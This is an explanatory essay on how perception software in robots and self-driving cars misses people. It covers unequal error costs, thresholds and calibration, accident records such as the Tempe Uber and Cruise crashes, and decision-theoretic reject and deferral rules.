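# When machine perception mistakes people for objects: setting and guaranteeing unequal error costs

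## The two errors and what a guarantee would mean

Learned perception is software, usually a neural network, that engineers train on examples to find and label things in sensor data such as camera images or laser scans. Self-driving cars use it to locate pedestrians and other vehicles, and warehouse robots use it to locate the goods they pick up. Two kinds of error matter when people share the space with such a machine. A miss occurs when the software overlooks a person or labels them as something else. A false alarm occurs when it treats an object, or nothing at all, as a person or an obstacle.

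A false alarm usually stops a robot for a few seconds, whereas a miss can kill someone. The cost ratio, λ, is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm, and it may be many thousands for a machine strong enough to crush a person. Engineers can build this ratio into the system at several points, from the training of the network to the layout of the factory floor. How far anyone can rely on the result depends a good deal on which point they choose.

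### From sensor to action

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey of perception software for autonomous vehicles, divides driving software into four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception usually runs in stages. Detection finds and labels the objects in a frame. Tracking then links them from one frame to the next, and prediction estimates where they will move.

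A camera frame shows a worker leaning over a conveyor belt. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina et al., 2025) describes how most detectors would process it. The network turns the image into a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, each with a position, a probability for every label on a fixed list, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector then deletes near-duplicates and compares the remaining scores with the decision threshold, the score at or above which the machine acts as if a person were present. If the box around the worker scores 0.3, the detector keeps it at a threshold of 0.2 but discards it at 0.5.

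Tracking, prediction and planning then work with the remaining boxes. A planner that receives no box for the worker may treat the worker's position as free space and send the arm through it. Stratil and colleagues list this propagation of detection errors among the weaknesses of modular software. An end-to-end system instead maps sensor data directly to planned motion. It has no such hand-over points, but it also produces no list of boxes that an engineer could check for the missing person.

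The confidence score looks like a probability but often isn't one. A calibrated score matches observed frequency, so one in ten cases scored 0.1 for "person" would be a person. Many detectors fall well short of that. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which covers detectors that take a written description of what to find, the same object could score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the object under the first wording and drop it under the second, even though the scene was the same.

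Missing a person in a single frame rarely causes a collision, because the machine usually processes several frames before contact. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) gives a formula for a robot working beside a person. If the two are on a collision course, the detector finds the person in a share *r* of frames, and the robot can process *m* frames before it is too late to respond, the probability of a collision is (1 − *r*)^*m*. With half a metre to spare, a closing speed of one metre per second and a tenth of a second per frame, *m* is 5. A detector that finds the person in 90% of frames then misses them in all five only once in 100,000 approaches.

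That figure depends on the optimistic assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state openly, that the frames are independent. If the worker's posture or a brown jacket caused the first miss, the next four frames show the same posture and jacket. In the extreme case, where all five frames succeed or fail together, the probability of failure is one in ten.

### Three ways to lose a person

The simplest way for a system to miss a person is to output no detection for them. Either the network produced a candidate box and the threshold removed it, or the network never produced one. Lowering the threshold can help only in the first case.

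A detection of a person can also pass the threshold with the wrong label. How much this matters depends on what the machine does with labels. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) includes a score that treats all animals as one class, on the grounds that finding an animal can matter far more than naming it correctly. A car that brakes for a deer labelled as a cow still responds correctly. But if a machine approaches some classes of object and avoids others, a confident wrong label is worse than no label, because it can send the machine towards the person.

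Some systems have no category for people. In a typical detector, the label probabilities add up to one over a fixed list. If the list contains only cartons, crates and sacks, the detector can only label a person as one of those or miss them, and changing the threshold cannot make it output "person". Other systems don't use labels. The packing robot in *PackLab* (2026) uses a general segmentation model to outline all the objects in a waiting area, then computes a grasp point at the top centre of each one. If the model outlined a hand resting there, the robot would compute a grasp point for the hand too.

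### Misses, false alarms and the operating point

To count errors, evaluators compare the detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a test of pedestrian detectors, counts two boxes as a match when the area they share is at least half the area they cover together. The miss rate is the fraction of people left unmatched. The test repeats this at thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because each threshold has its own operating point, which is the pair of miss rate and false-alarm rate it produces.

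Overall accuracy, the share of frames the software gets right, is a poor guide to how well it detects people when few frames contain them. The table uses invented figures for one detector at two thresholds, on 10,000 frames, 20 of which contain a person.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a person: found | 10 | 19 |
| Frames with a person: missed | 10 | 1 |
| Frames without a person: correct | 9,980 | 9,681 |
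| Frames without a person: false alarm | 0 | 299 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| Miss rate | 50% | 5% |

At the high threshold, the detector is 99.9% accurate but misses half the people. Software that never reported anyone would be 99.8% accurate. The low threshold is less accurate, but it produces nine fewer misses and 299 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

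Researchers who build detectors usually report average precision, or its mean over all classes (mAP), rather than plain accuracy. Recall is the share of real objects found, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the formula AP = Σ (R_n − R_{n−1}) P_n, where R_n and P_n are recall and precision at the n-th threshold. For example, a detector with two thresholds might find half the people with perfect precision at the stricter one, and 90% with a precision of 0.6 at the looser one. Its average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74, whichever threshold the machine uses. Because average precision combines many thresholds, it doesn't show the recall and precision at the single threshold a deployed machine runs at.

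Other common scores fix a threshold but weigh the errors oddly. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, review one called MODA, which adds misses and false alarms, divides by the number of real objects and subtracts the result from one. This in effect sets λ to 1. Their own metric multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the harm a missed object could cause. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect and 0 if it would probably be fatal.

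The two styles of scoring can give very different results. *EPSM* (2025) applies a similar safety score to a collection of driving scenes called DeepAccident. Precision, recall and their combined score all averaged above 0.95, but the safety score for objects averaged about 0.7 and fell as low as 0.02, because in some scenes the few objects missed were the critical ones. The older scores still have some use, since better perception mostly went with higher safety, but they fail in the cases that matter most here.

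### A robot that cannot avoid everything

A palletising robot lifts boxes from a conveyor belt and stacks them. *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* (2025) describes a similar robot in an industrial warehouse, with an arm that can carry 210 kg. The belt stops when a light sensor detects a box, a neural network outlines the box in the camera image, and the arm lowers a gripper that adjusts to the box's size.

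A palletising robot must grip boxes but never a person. A vehicle can in principle steer around or brake for everything solid, which limits the damage a wrong label can do, but a palletiser has to reach for objects. The Korea Times (2023) reported that a man died at a South Korean distribution centre after a robot that had been stacking boxes of peppers pressed him against a conveyor belt. According to police, the robot appeared to have identified him as a box.

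Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. Here it is a heavy arm moving within reach of a worker. A safety function is a part of the machine whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury, such as the circuit that cuts power when someone opens a gate, and it must meet a rated reliability. The glossary of ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, defines a safe state as the condition a machine enters to avoid unreasonable risk. For the palletiser this is normally standstill, provided the arm stops before contact and not while it is pressing someone against the belt.

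### Four things people mean by building in the asymmetry

Some engineers mean a weight used in training. Training adjusts a network to reduce a total penalty, and the weight makes a missed person count λ times as much as a false alarm in that total. The network then tends to report people more readily. But the weight applies to the training examples, and it sets no limit on how often the finished network will miss people who weren't in those examples.

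Others leave the network unchanged and adjust the threshold. When λ is high, the threshold should be low, so that the arm stops even when the score for a person is low. Decision theory gives the exact threshold if the scores are calibrated probabilities. If a worker in an unusual posture gets a score that is far too low, the arm still moves even though the threshold is correct.

A third group asks for a statistical bound on misses. The engineer uses a held-out set, labelled data that played no part in training, to choose a threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a chosen limit. The method of Andéol and colleagues does this for almost any detector and any held-out set large enough for that limit. It assumes that the held-out images and the future ones are independent draws from the same source. A change in weather is enough to violate this assumption. Taylor, Picón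 and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a limit of 20% missed objects on road images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. A single threshold for all conditions missed 25% in fog. Separate thresholds for each condition stayed within the limit, both on these images and on a second collection that included night scenes, but they produced from 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a palletiser that stops at each one.

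In the most demanding sense, a guarantee means that the design prevents a wrong label from causing the harm. A fence with a locked gate works this way, and so does separation monitoring, in which the machine measures its distance to a person and stops before reaching them. If the palletiser's network labels a worker as a carton, the arm still does not reach the worker. The guarantee depends instead on other assumptions, such as that the gate switch works and that the arm stops as quickly as the designer calculated.

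The weight and the threshold give a trained or tuned asymmetry, which makes the machine more cautious by an amount that tests measure only on the test data. A guaranteed asymmetry is a conditional statement that someone can check. If the listed assumptions hold, misses stay below a stated rate, or a miss does not lead to contact. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, show what happens when such assumptions do not fully hold. They simulated cars that follow the vehicle ahead by camera, and corrected the perception during the drive using a precomputed description of its errors. The correction made 73% of 45 previously unsafe scenarios safe and added only 2.8% to the average completion time. The other 27% remained unsafe, and in these the description did not fully fit the real errors.

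Even a valid bound on a detector's errors may be in the wrong unit for a safety standard. The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2023) grades the safety-related parts of machine controls by dangerous failures per hour. Fowler's *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (2022) sets out the equivalent bands in IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems. For functions in frequent use, even the most lenient band allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A statistical bound on a detector usually limits missed objects per image. To convert that into dangerous failures per hour, an engineer needs to know how often people come within reach of the arm, how many frames the software has before contact, and whether its misses come singly or in long runs.

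## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators can sometimes go through a machine's log in tenths of a second and tell whether it lost track of a person for a single frame or for several seconds. The logs of two road crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, are public in unusual detail. Records of factory accidents are much less detailed, and they mostly suggest a different kind of failure.

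### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running experimental driving software built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's behaviour from the car's recorded data and described it step by step in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

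The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal it assigned for that label and from the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was to continue along that lane. If the label changed, the software discarded the history. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

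The log shows how these rules applied to the woman as she walked from the car's left towards its lane. The car was doing about 44 mph for most of this time.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the label is new |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
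| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, because the label is new |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds |

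A few successive positions would have shown that the pedestrian was walking towards the car's lane. But each time her label changed, the software had no earlier positions to compare, so it assumed she was standing still. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software expected her to travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

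The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the design, which did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people on the road, and ATG's training course used motorised dummies to rehearse the situation.

Class-agnostic detection, which detects an object without classifying it, had worked almost from the start, but the labels were wrong for more than five seconds. A calculation that assumed errors were independent from frame to frame would put the probability of such a long run near zero.

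The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake then. ATG had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. ATG called this action suppression. The software did not warn the operator when it began. If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards within the two limits, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, because ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

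ATG told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the operator was the primary countermeasure in such situations. In effect, ATG let the software treat a false alarm as the worse error and relied on the operator to catch what the software missed.

That arrangement can be reasonable for experimental software, provided the person is watching. But ATG had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing camera. On the crash trip, the operator spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and ATG's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

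The second in which the system suppressed braking probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when suppression began. If it had braked immediately, with braking force increasing no faster than ATG allowed, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. When the radar first detected her, she was more than 100 metres away, and the car could have stopped well before reaching her.

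ATG had also disabled the SUV's built-in automatic emergency braking, a separate Volvo system that could respond to pedestrians. It was off whenever ATG's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. In 17 of them, the system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The real result might have been worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at roughly 43 mph, the top of the range in which the system could help a pedestrian.

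After the crash, ATG changed the rules evident in the log. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. ATG dropped action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash. It also raised the limit on jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 20 m/s³, left Volvo's system on and put a second operator back in the car.

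When ATG ran the crash through the new software, the car labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. ATG's engineers had more reason to study this scene than any other, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. ATG also reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

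### San Francisco, October 2023

In the San Francisco accident, the software of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, labeled a woman correctly for more than half a minute, then lost track of her when she was in most danger. Cruise (2024) released its law firm's report on the accident with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two documents and disputes some of their conclusions.

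On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street against the signal, in front of the taxi and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane. The taxi more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. She did, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The paths the taxi predicted for the woman and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision, but its software checked only whether either of them would cross the taxi's path.

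The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did and threw her into the taxi's lane. Within a second of the first impact, the taxi was tracking her only intermittently. It started to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her. By then it no longer tracked her as a pedestrian and was responding to an unidentified obstacle, which Exponent called "occupied space". It struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

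The software then selected a response to the collision. Cruise had built an asymmetry into this step by treating everything the taxi hit that was not a motor vehicle, including anything unclassified, as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore concluded that the unsteady label did not contribute to what followed. The decisive error was that the software misjudged the woman's position and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It determined which side of the car had been hit from the object's last tracked position, but the taxi's body hid most of her from the relevant lidars, leaving only a raised leg in view.

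Cruise had specified that after a side collision the taxi should pull over into the outermost lane, a milder response than an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. It set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman roughly six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but never labelled or tracked them. The taxi stopped because her body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software registered as a fault in the vehicle. According to the law firm's report, the taxi could otherwise have kept driving for up to 30 metres.

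The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the definition doesn't require the risk to be minimal. Pulling out of traffic is sensible for a car with a failing sensor, but dangerous when a person is underneath. A state is therefore safe only relative to the machine's information about its surroundings, which may be very limited after a collision.

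*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the taxi should have waited for confirmation from a remote operator before moving again. Cruise's remote staff did connect within seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting can block traffic, and Cruise was already in dispute with the city over vehicles that blocked roads and got in the way of emergency crews. Still, after a known collision with something that might be a person, blocking a lane because of a false alarm does very little harm.

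Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent thought it perhaps could not, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that stopping in time was physically possible. Exponent calculated that the taxi had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, which is also when she landed in the lane. A car that waited for her to appear there would have needed to react instantly, but one that braked when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds more. Exponent suggested that even this might not have been enough, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure.

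Cruise hired both the law firm and Exponent but did not ask either to judge its safety practices as a whole. Smith (2024) adds that the law firm also had General Motors as a client and did not report on that company's internal discussions. The second-by-second data are probably more reliable than the judgements about what could have been avoided.

### Goseong, November 2023

Far less is public about the death at the South Korean distribution centre in Goseong on 7 November 2023. The man, who was in his forties, worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* and The Korea Times both reported the police's initial view of the cause.

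A day later, the police gave a different account. In the Associated Press report *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kim quoted the head of investigations at the local station, who said the robot did not use artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second officer, who did not want to be named, said security video showed the man holding a box near the robot, and that the box had probably triggered the sensor. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

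The later account is better supported because it draws on the video and the type of machine involved, but it isn't conclusive. The detail about the box comes from an anonymous officer, and the police, who leaned towards human error, were still looking for technical defects at the time. The press does not seem to have reported how the inquiry ended.

If the second officer was right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and a more accurate box detector would have sent the arm to the same place. The machine apparently could not detect that a person was holding the box, so changing the threshold would not have helped. The story of the robot that mistook a man for a box of peppers is weak evidence of a labelling error.

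### Inside the robot's working area

Other records of robot accidents describe much the same situation, with someone within reach of the machine when it moves. In July 1984 a hydraulic robot in the United States pinned a die-cast operator against a steel safety pole, and he later died. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, notes that he had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had completed a week's robotics course three weeks earlier. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* records that the back end of the robot caught him, so a camera pointed only at the gripper would have missed him.

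Recent cases are similar. In Japan in June 2025, a temporary worker leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment, and the robot trapped him. He died the following January, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), an official list of workplace deaths. In Queensland, a robotic arm at a food-packaging company reactivated in January 2025, knocked a worker over and broke three of their ribs. The company pleaded guilty to breaching its safety duty, and the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor reported its sentencing in July 2026.

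The closest parallel to the 2023 death happened in the same Korean county, Goseong, on 21 September 2026. Workers at a food factory were testing a pallet-loading machine when it developed a fault. They stopped it, dealt with the problem and were told to leave the area. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports that whoever restarted the machine failed to notice a man still inside, tidying the goods on a pallet. The machine crushed his upper body, and he died four days later.

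*오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026) reported that labour ministry investigators found nobody had applied lockout and tagging. In this procedure, workers put a lock and a warning tag on the power switch before entering a machine, so that nobody can restart it while they are inside. The dead man's regular job was driving a forklift, which was unrelated to maintaining the robot.

The published accounts of these cases focus on who was inside and what set the machine moving. None describes software that misclassified a person. Better perception, such as a sensor that blocked a restart while anyone was inside, might still have saved some of the victims. Such a sensor would have to cover the whole area the machine can reach, but it would not need to distinguish a worker from a carton.

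### Why the cases give no rates

A single well-documented accident can prove that a mechanism exists, but not how often it operates. The Tempe log establishes that relabelling erased the woman's tracking history, and engineers can look for the same rule in other software without waiting for a second death. ATG's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, the fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents, and in none of them did a test car hit a pedestrian. The investigators gave no count of people whom the software mislabelled on those trips but who were not in the car's lane.

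Cruise's law firm described the San Francisco case as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. One event is too few to estimate the injury rate precisely. One injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in a million miles to one in 200 million.

Workplace statistics cover more accidents but in less detail. Asia Business Daily cites 355 casualties from industrial robots in South Korea between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. Machines caught or pinched the victim in 53% of cases and struck them in 34%. These categories describe the injury, so "caught" would include both a man whom a robot mistook for a box and a man whom a colleague failed to see.

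OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lets anyone search its accident files by keyword. In *Accident Search Results*, the cases listed for "robot" include an employee crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also one who died of natural causes and one killed while lubricating machine rollers. Counting the entries would therefore overstate the number of robot deaths. Even an accurate count would need to be compared with the hours people spend within reach of robots, which neither the Korean figures nor the American list includes.

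## What decision theory prescribes when one error is far worse

Accident records show how machines come to miss people, but we can't use them to work out how cautious a machine should be. With decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, we can calculate that from only two numbers, the probability that a person is present and the cost ratio λ.

### The cost table and the threshold

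*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from a table with a row for each action and a column for each state of the world. The table below is for the palletising robot, with one false alarm as the unit of cost.

| | Person present | No person present |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if a person is present | 0 | 1 |
| Act as if there is only an object | λ | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that a person is present. Acting as if there is only an object has an expected loss of λ*p*, and acting as if a person is present has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The cautious action is at least as good when 1 − *p* ≤ λ*p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

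The arm should stop when the probability that an object is a person exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 only if the two errors are equally bad. If crushing a person is 10,000 times as bad as a pointless stop (λ = 10,000), the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The arm should then stop even for something that is almost certainly a carton. Similarly, in Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

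Elkan also warns against measuring the entries from different baselines. In a widely used set of German credit data, refusing a loan costs 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if they would have repaid. The two entries should be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged either way. The robot's table has a similar flaw, since stopping the arm loses the same few seconds whether or not someone is there. Changing the top-left entry from 0 to 1 corrects this and moves the threshold from 1/(1 + λ) to 1/λ. The difference is negligible when λ is 10,000, but it matters more once the machine has three actions to choose from.

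### Scores that must be right near zero

The rule works only if the score is calibrated near the threshold, where underestimating the probability can be more costly than overestimating it. If the true probability is 0.001 and the network outputs 0.00005, the arm moves at an average cost of 10, when stopping would have cost 1. If the true probability is 0.00001 and the network outputs 0.0002, the arm stops at a cost of 1, when moving would have cost 0.1 on average.

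Engineers seldom check whether scores this low are calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) studied a family of detectors that output hundreds of candidate boxes per image. These networks learn to give one box per object a calibrated score and to push the scores of the others towards zero, even when those boxes also fit the object accurately. A near-zero score can therefore mean either that there is no person or that another box already accounts for them, and the detector's output doesn't show which box has the calibrated score. Park and colleagues report that earlier studies often measured calibration only on boxes that scored above 0.3, which is 3,000 times the palletiser's threshold.

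Including the low scores doesn't solve the problem, because they cluster near zero and distort the usual calibration measure, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. If the detector produced no box for a person, there is also no score to check. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) notes that good average calibration over the whole range can hide a failure at the threshold.

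Showing that an error is very unlikely also takes a lot of data. *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* (Allikivi, Järve and Kull, 2024) replaces the best estimate of a probability with a lower bound that the data support at 99% confidence. In its example, a car must judge whether the road is clear. A run of 2,000 clear cases supports a probability of only about 0.998, so the chance of an obstacle could still be 0.002, which is 20 times the palletiser's threshold of 0.0001. By the same formula, supporting a probability of 0.9999 that no person is present would take about 46,000 cases with similar scores and no people in any of them.

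Allikivi and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 simulated data sets, because the true probabilities are unknown in real data. Three standard calibration methods overstated the probability of the safe outcome about half the time. The simpler of the two cautious methods did so in under 0.2% of cases, but it makes the machine stop more often than necessary.

Probability estimates can be less reliable when the event is rare. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) includes a simulation with 100,000 cases, about 220 of them positive, and a network that pushed its scores towards 0 or 1. Correcting the scores analytically for undersampling gave estimates that were too low for small probabilities. For a palletiser, underestimating the probability that a person is present is more dangerous than overestimating it.

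If λ is fixed, the machine's decision depends only on whether *p* is above or below the threshold, so the scores need to be accurate only there. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that a score calibrated at a single point may be highly unreliable elsewhere. If the cost ratio changes, or people become more common, the engineer has to move the threshold to a part of the range where nobody has checked the scores.

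### When people become more common

A score that is correct for one population is wrong for another in which people are more or less common. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the score, which is simplest in terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The corrected odds are the original odds multiplied by the odds of meeting a person in the new setting and divided by the odds of meeting one in the old setting.

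Suppose an engineer calibrated the palletiser on images of which one in 1,000 contained a person. During maintenance, one image in 20 contains a person. An outline that scored 0.00005 in normal running was well below the threshold. Correcting for the higher base rate multiplies its odds by about 53, even though the image and the network have not changed. The probability is now 0.0026, which is above the threshold, so the arm should stop.

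The formula holds only if people appear more or less often than before but look the same. During maintenance they look different, because technicians crouch, reach into the machine and hold boxes in front of them. An engineer who knows that people are about to enter can at least raise the base rate by hand, but a rise that nobody has noticed is harder to correct for.

### Stopping as a third choice

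C. K. Chow added a third action, the reject option, to the table in 1957, in work on machines that read printed characters. The machine could decline to name a character and leave it to someone else. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the general relation between the share of cases a system rejects and the share it gets wrong.

In Chow's version, both errors cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of 0.2, where the machine chooses a label if that label's probability is above 0.8 and otherwise rejects. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the rule for unequal costs, in which each threshold depends on the rejection cost divided by the cost of one of the errors.

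For the palletiser, rejection could mean pausing for a few seconds to take a second look, at a cost of 0.2. The full response to a person would be to cut the power and send someone to inspect the cell, which costs 1 if nobody is there. Missing a person costs 10,000.

| Action | Average cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as an object | 10,000*p* | *p* is below 0.00002 |
| Pause | 0.2 | *p* is between 0.00002 and 0.8 |
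| Treat as a person | 1 − *p* | *p* is above 0.8 |

Allowing a pause with a small loss lowers the threshold for moving freely from 0.0001 to 0.00002, so the machine is more cautious at the lower end. As the loss from pausing increases, the two thresholds approach each other. They meet when that loss reaches λ/(1 + λ), here 0.9999, and beyond that the middle band is empty.

Many machines can respond to a person only by stopping. An unnecessary stop is then the same event as a false alarm, so it also costs 1, which is above the limit of 0.9999. The middle band vanishes, and the rule with two actions applies again. If a short pause protects a person as well as a full shutdown does, the shutdown is pointless and the machine should pause whenever *p* reaches 0.00002. Three actions are worth having only if a shutdown does something for the person that a pause does not, such as preventing a restart.

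Rejecting uncertain detections can also make a system less safe. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) describes detectors that become safer by discarding unreliable detections, with a threshold that depends on the costs. That makes sense where false detections are the danger. On a palletiser, discarding an uncertain detection of a person produces a miss, so the machine has to pause instead.

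The cost of stopping also depends on where the machine is. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of self-driving vehicles that stopped in bad places. One obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin, and about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood. The collection gives no rate for such events, but it shows that a single stopping cost of 0.2 would be wrong for a road vehicle. That single value is more plausible for a robot arm inside a cell, as long as the arm is not already pressing on someone.

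### Learning when to reject

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and proposes a separate reject threshold for each class. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri train two functions together, one to choose the label and one to decide whether to reject.

Cortes and colleagues argue that a score can be far from the decision boundary and still be unreliable. In their simplest example, each case is a single number, and the best classifier splits the line at one point. The cases it should reject lie at one end, well away from the split, so no band around the split can capture them. A palletiser's network might likewise give a confidently low score to anyone behind shrink-wrap. A separate rejector could learn that shrink-wrap makes the score unreliable. In experiments,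 this approach improved notably on the best existing method based on confidence alone. However, it weights both kinds of error equally, so a palletiser would need a version that includes λ.

A learned rejector also depends on the examples it was trained on. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases where two labels are plausible, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity, so it cannot help a worker whose unusual posture results in a score far below the threshold.

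### Handing the decision to a human

Learning to defer is a form of rejection in which the system considers how accurate the human is. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) traces the idea from a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues to methods that choose among several experts. In the standard form, the system hands a case to the human when the human is at least as likely to be right.

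That standard counts all errors equally, but when their costs are unequal, asking even a good human can be worse than shutting down. Suppose the palletiser pauses and sends the image to an operator, whose answer decides whether the arm moves on. If the operator overlooks one person in 100, asking has an average cost of 0.2 + 100*p*, even if they never raise a false alarm. Asking then has the lowest average cost only up to a probability of about 0.008, rather than 0.8. For an inattentive operator who overlooks half the people, this range shrinks to between 0.00004 and 0.00016.

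It is hard to stay attentive in this job. At the lower threshold of 0.00002, only one case in 50,000 contains a person, so an operator who always clicks "clear" is nearly always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a related effect, in which every case the system hands over adds to the human's workload and eventually lowers their accuracy. The paper's system learns to ration the cases it hands over, and it was more accurate than earlier methods that handed over the same share. The tests used humans simulated from standard fatigue curves.

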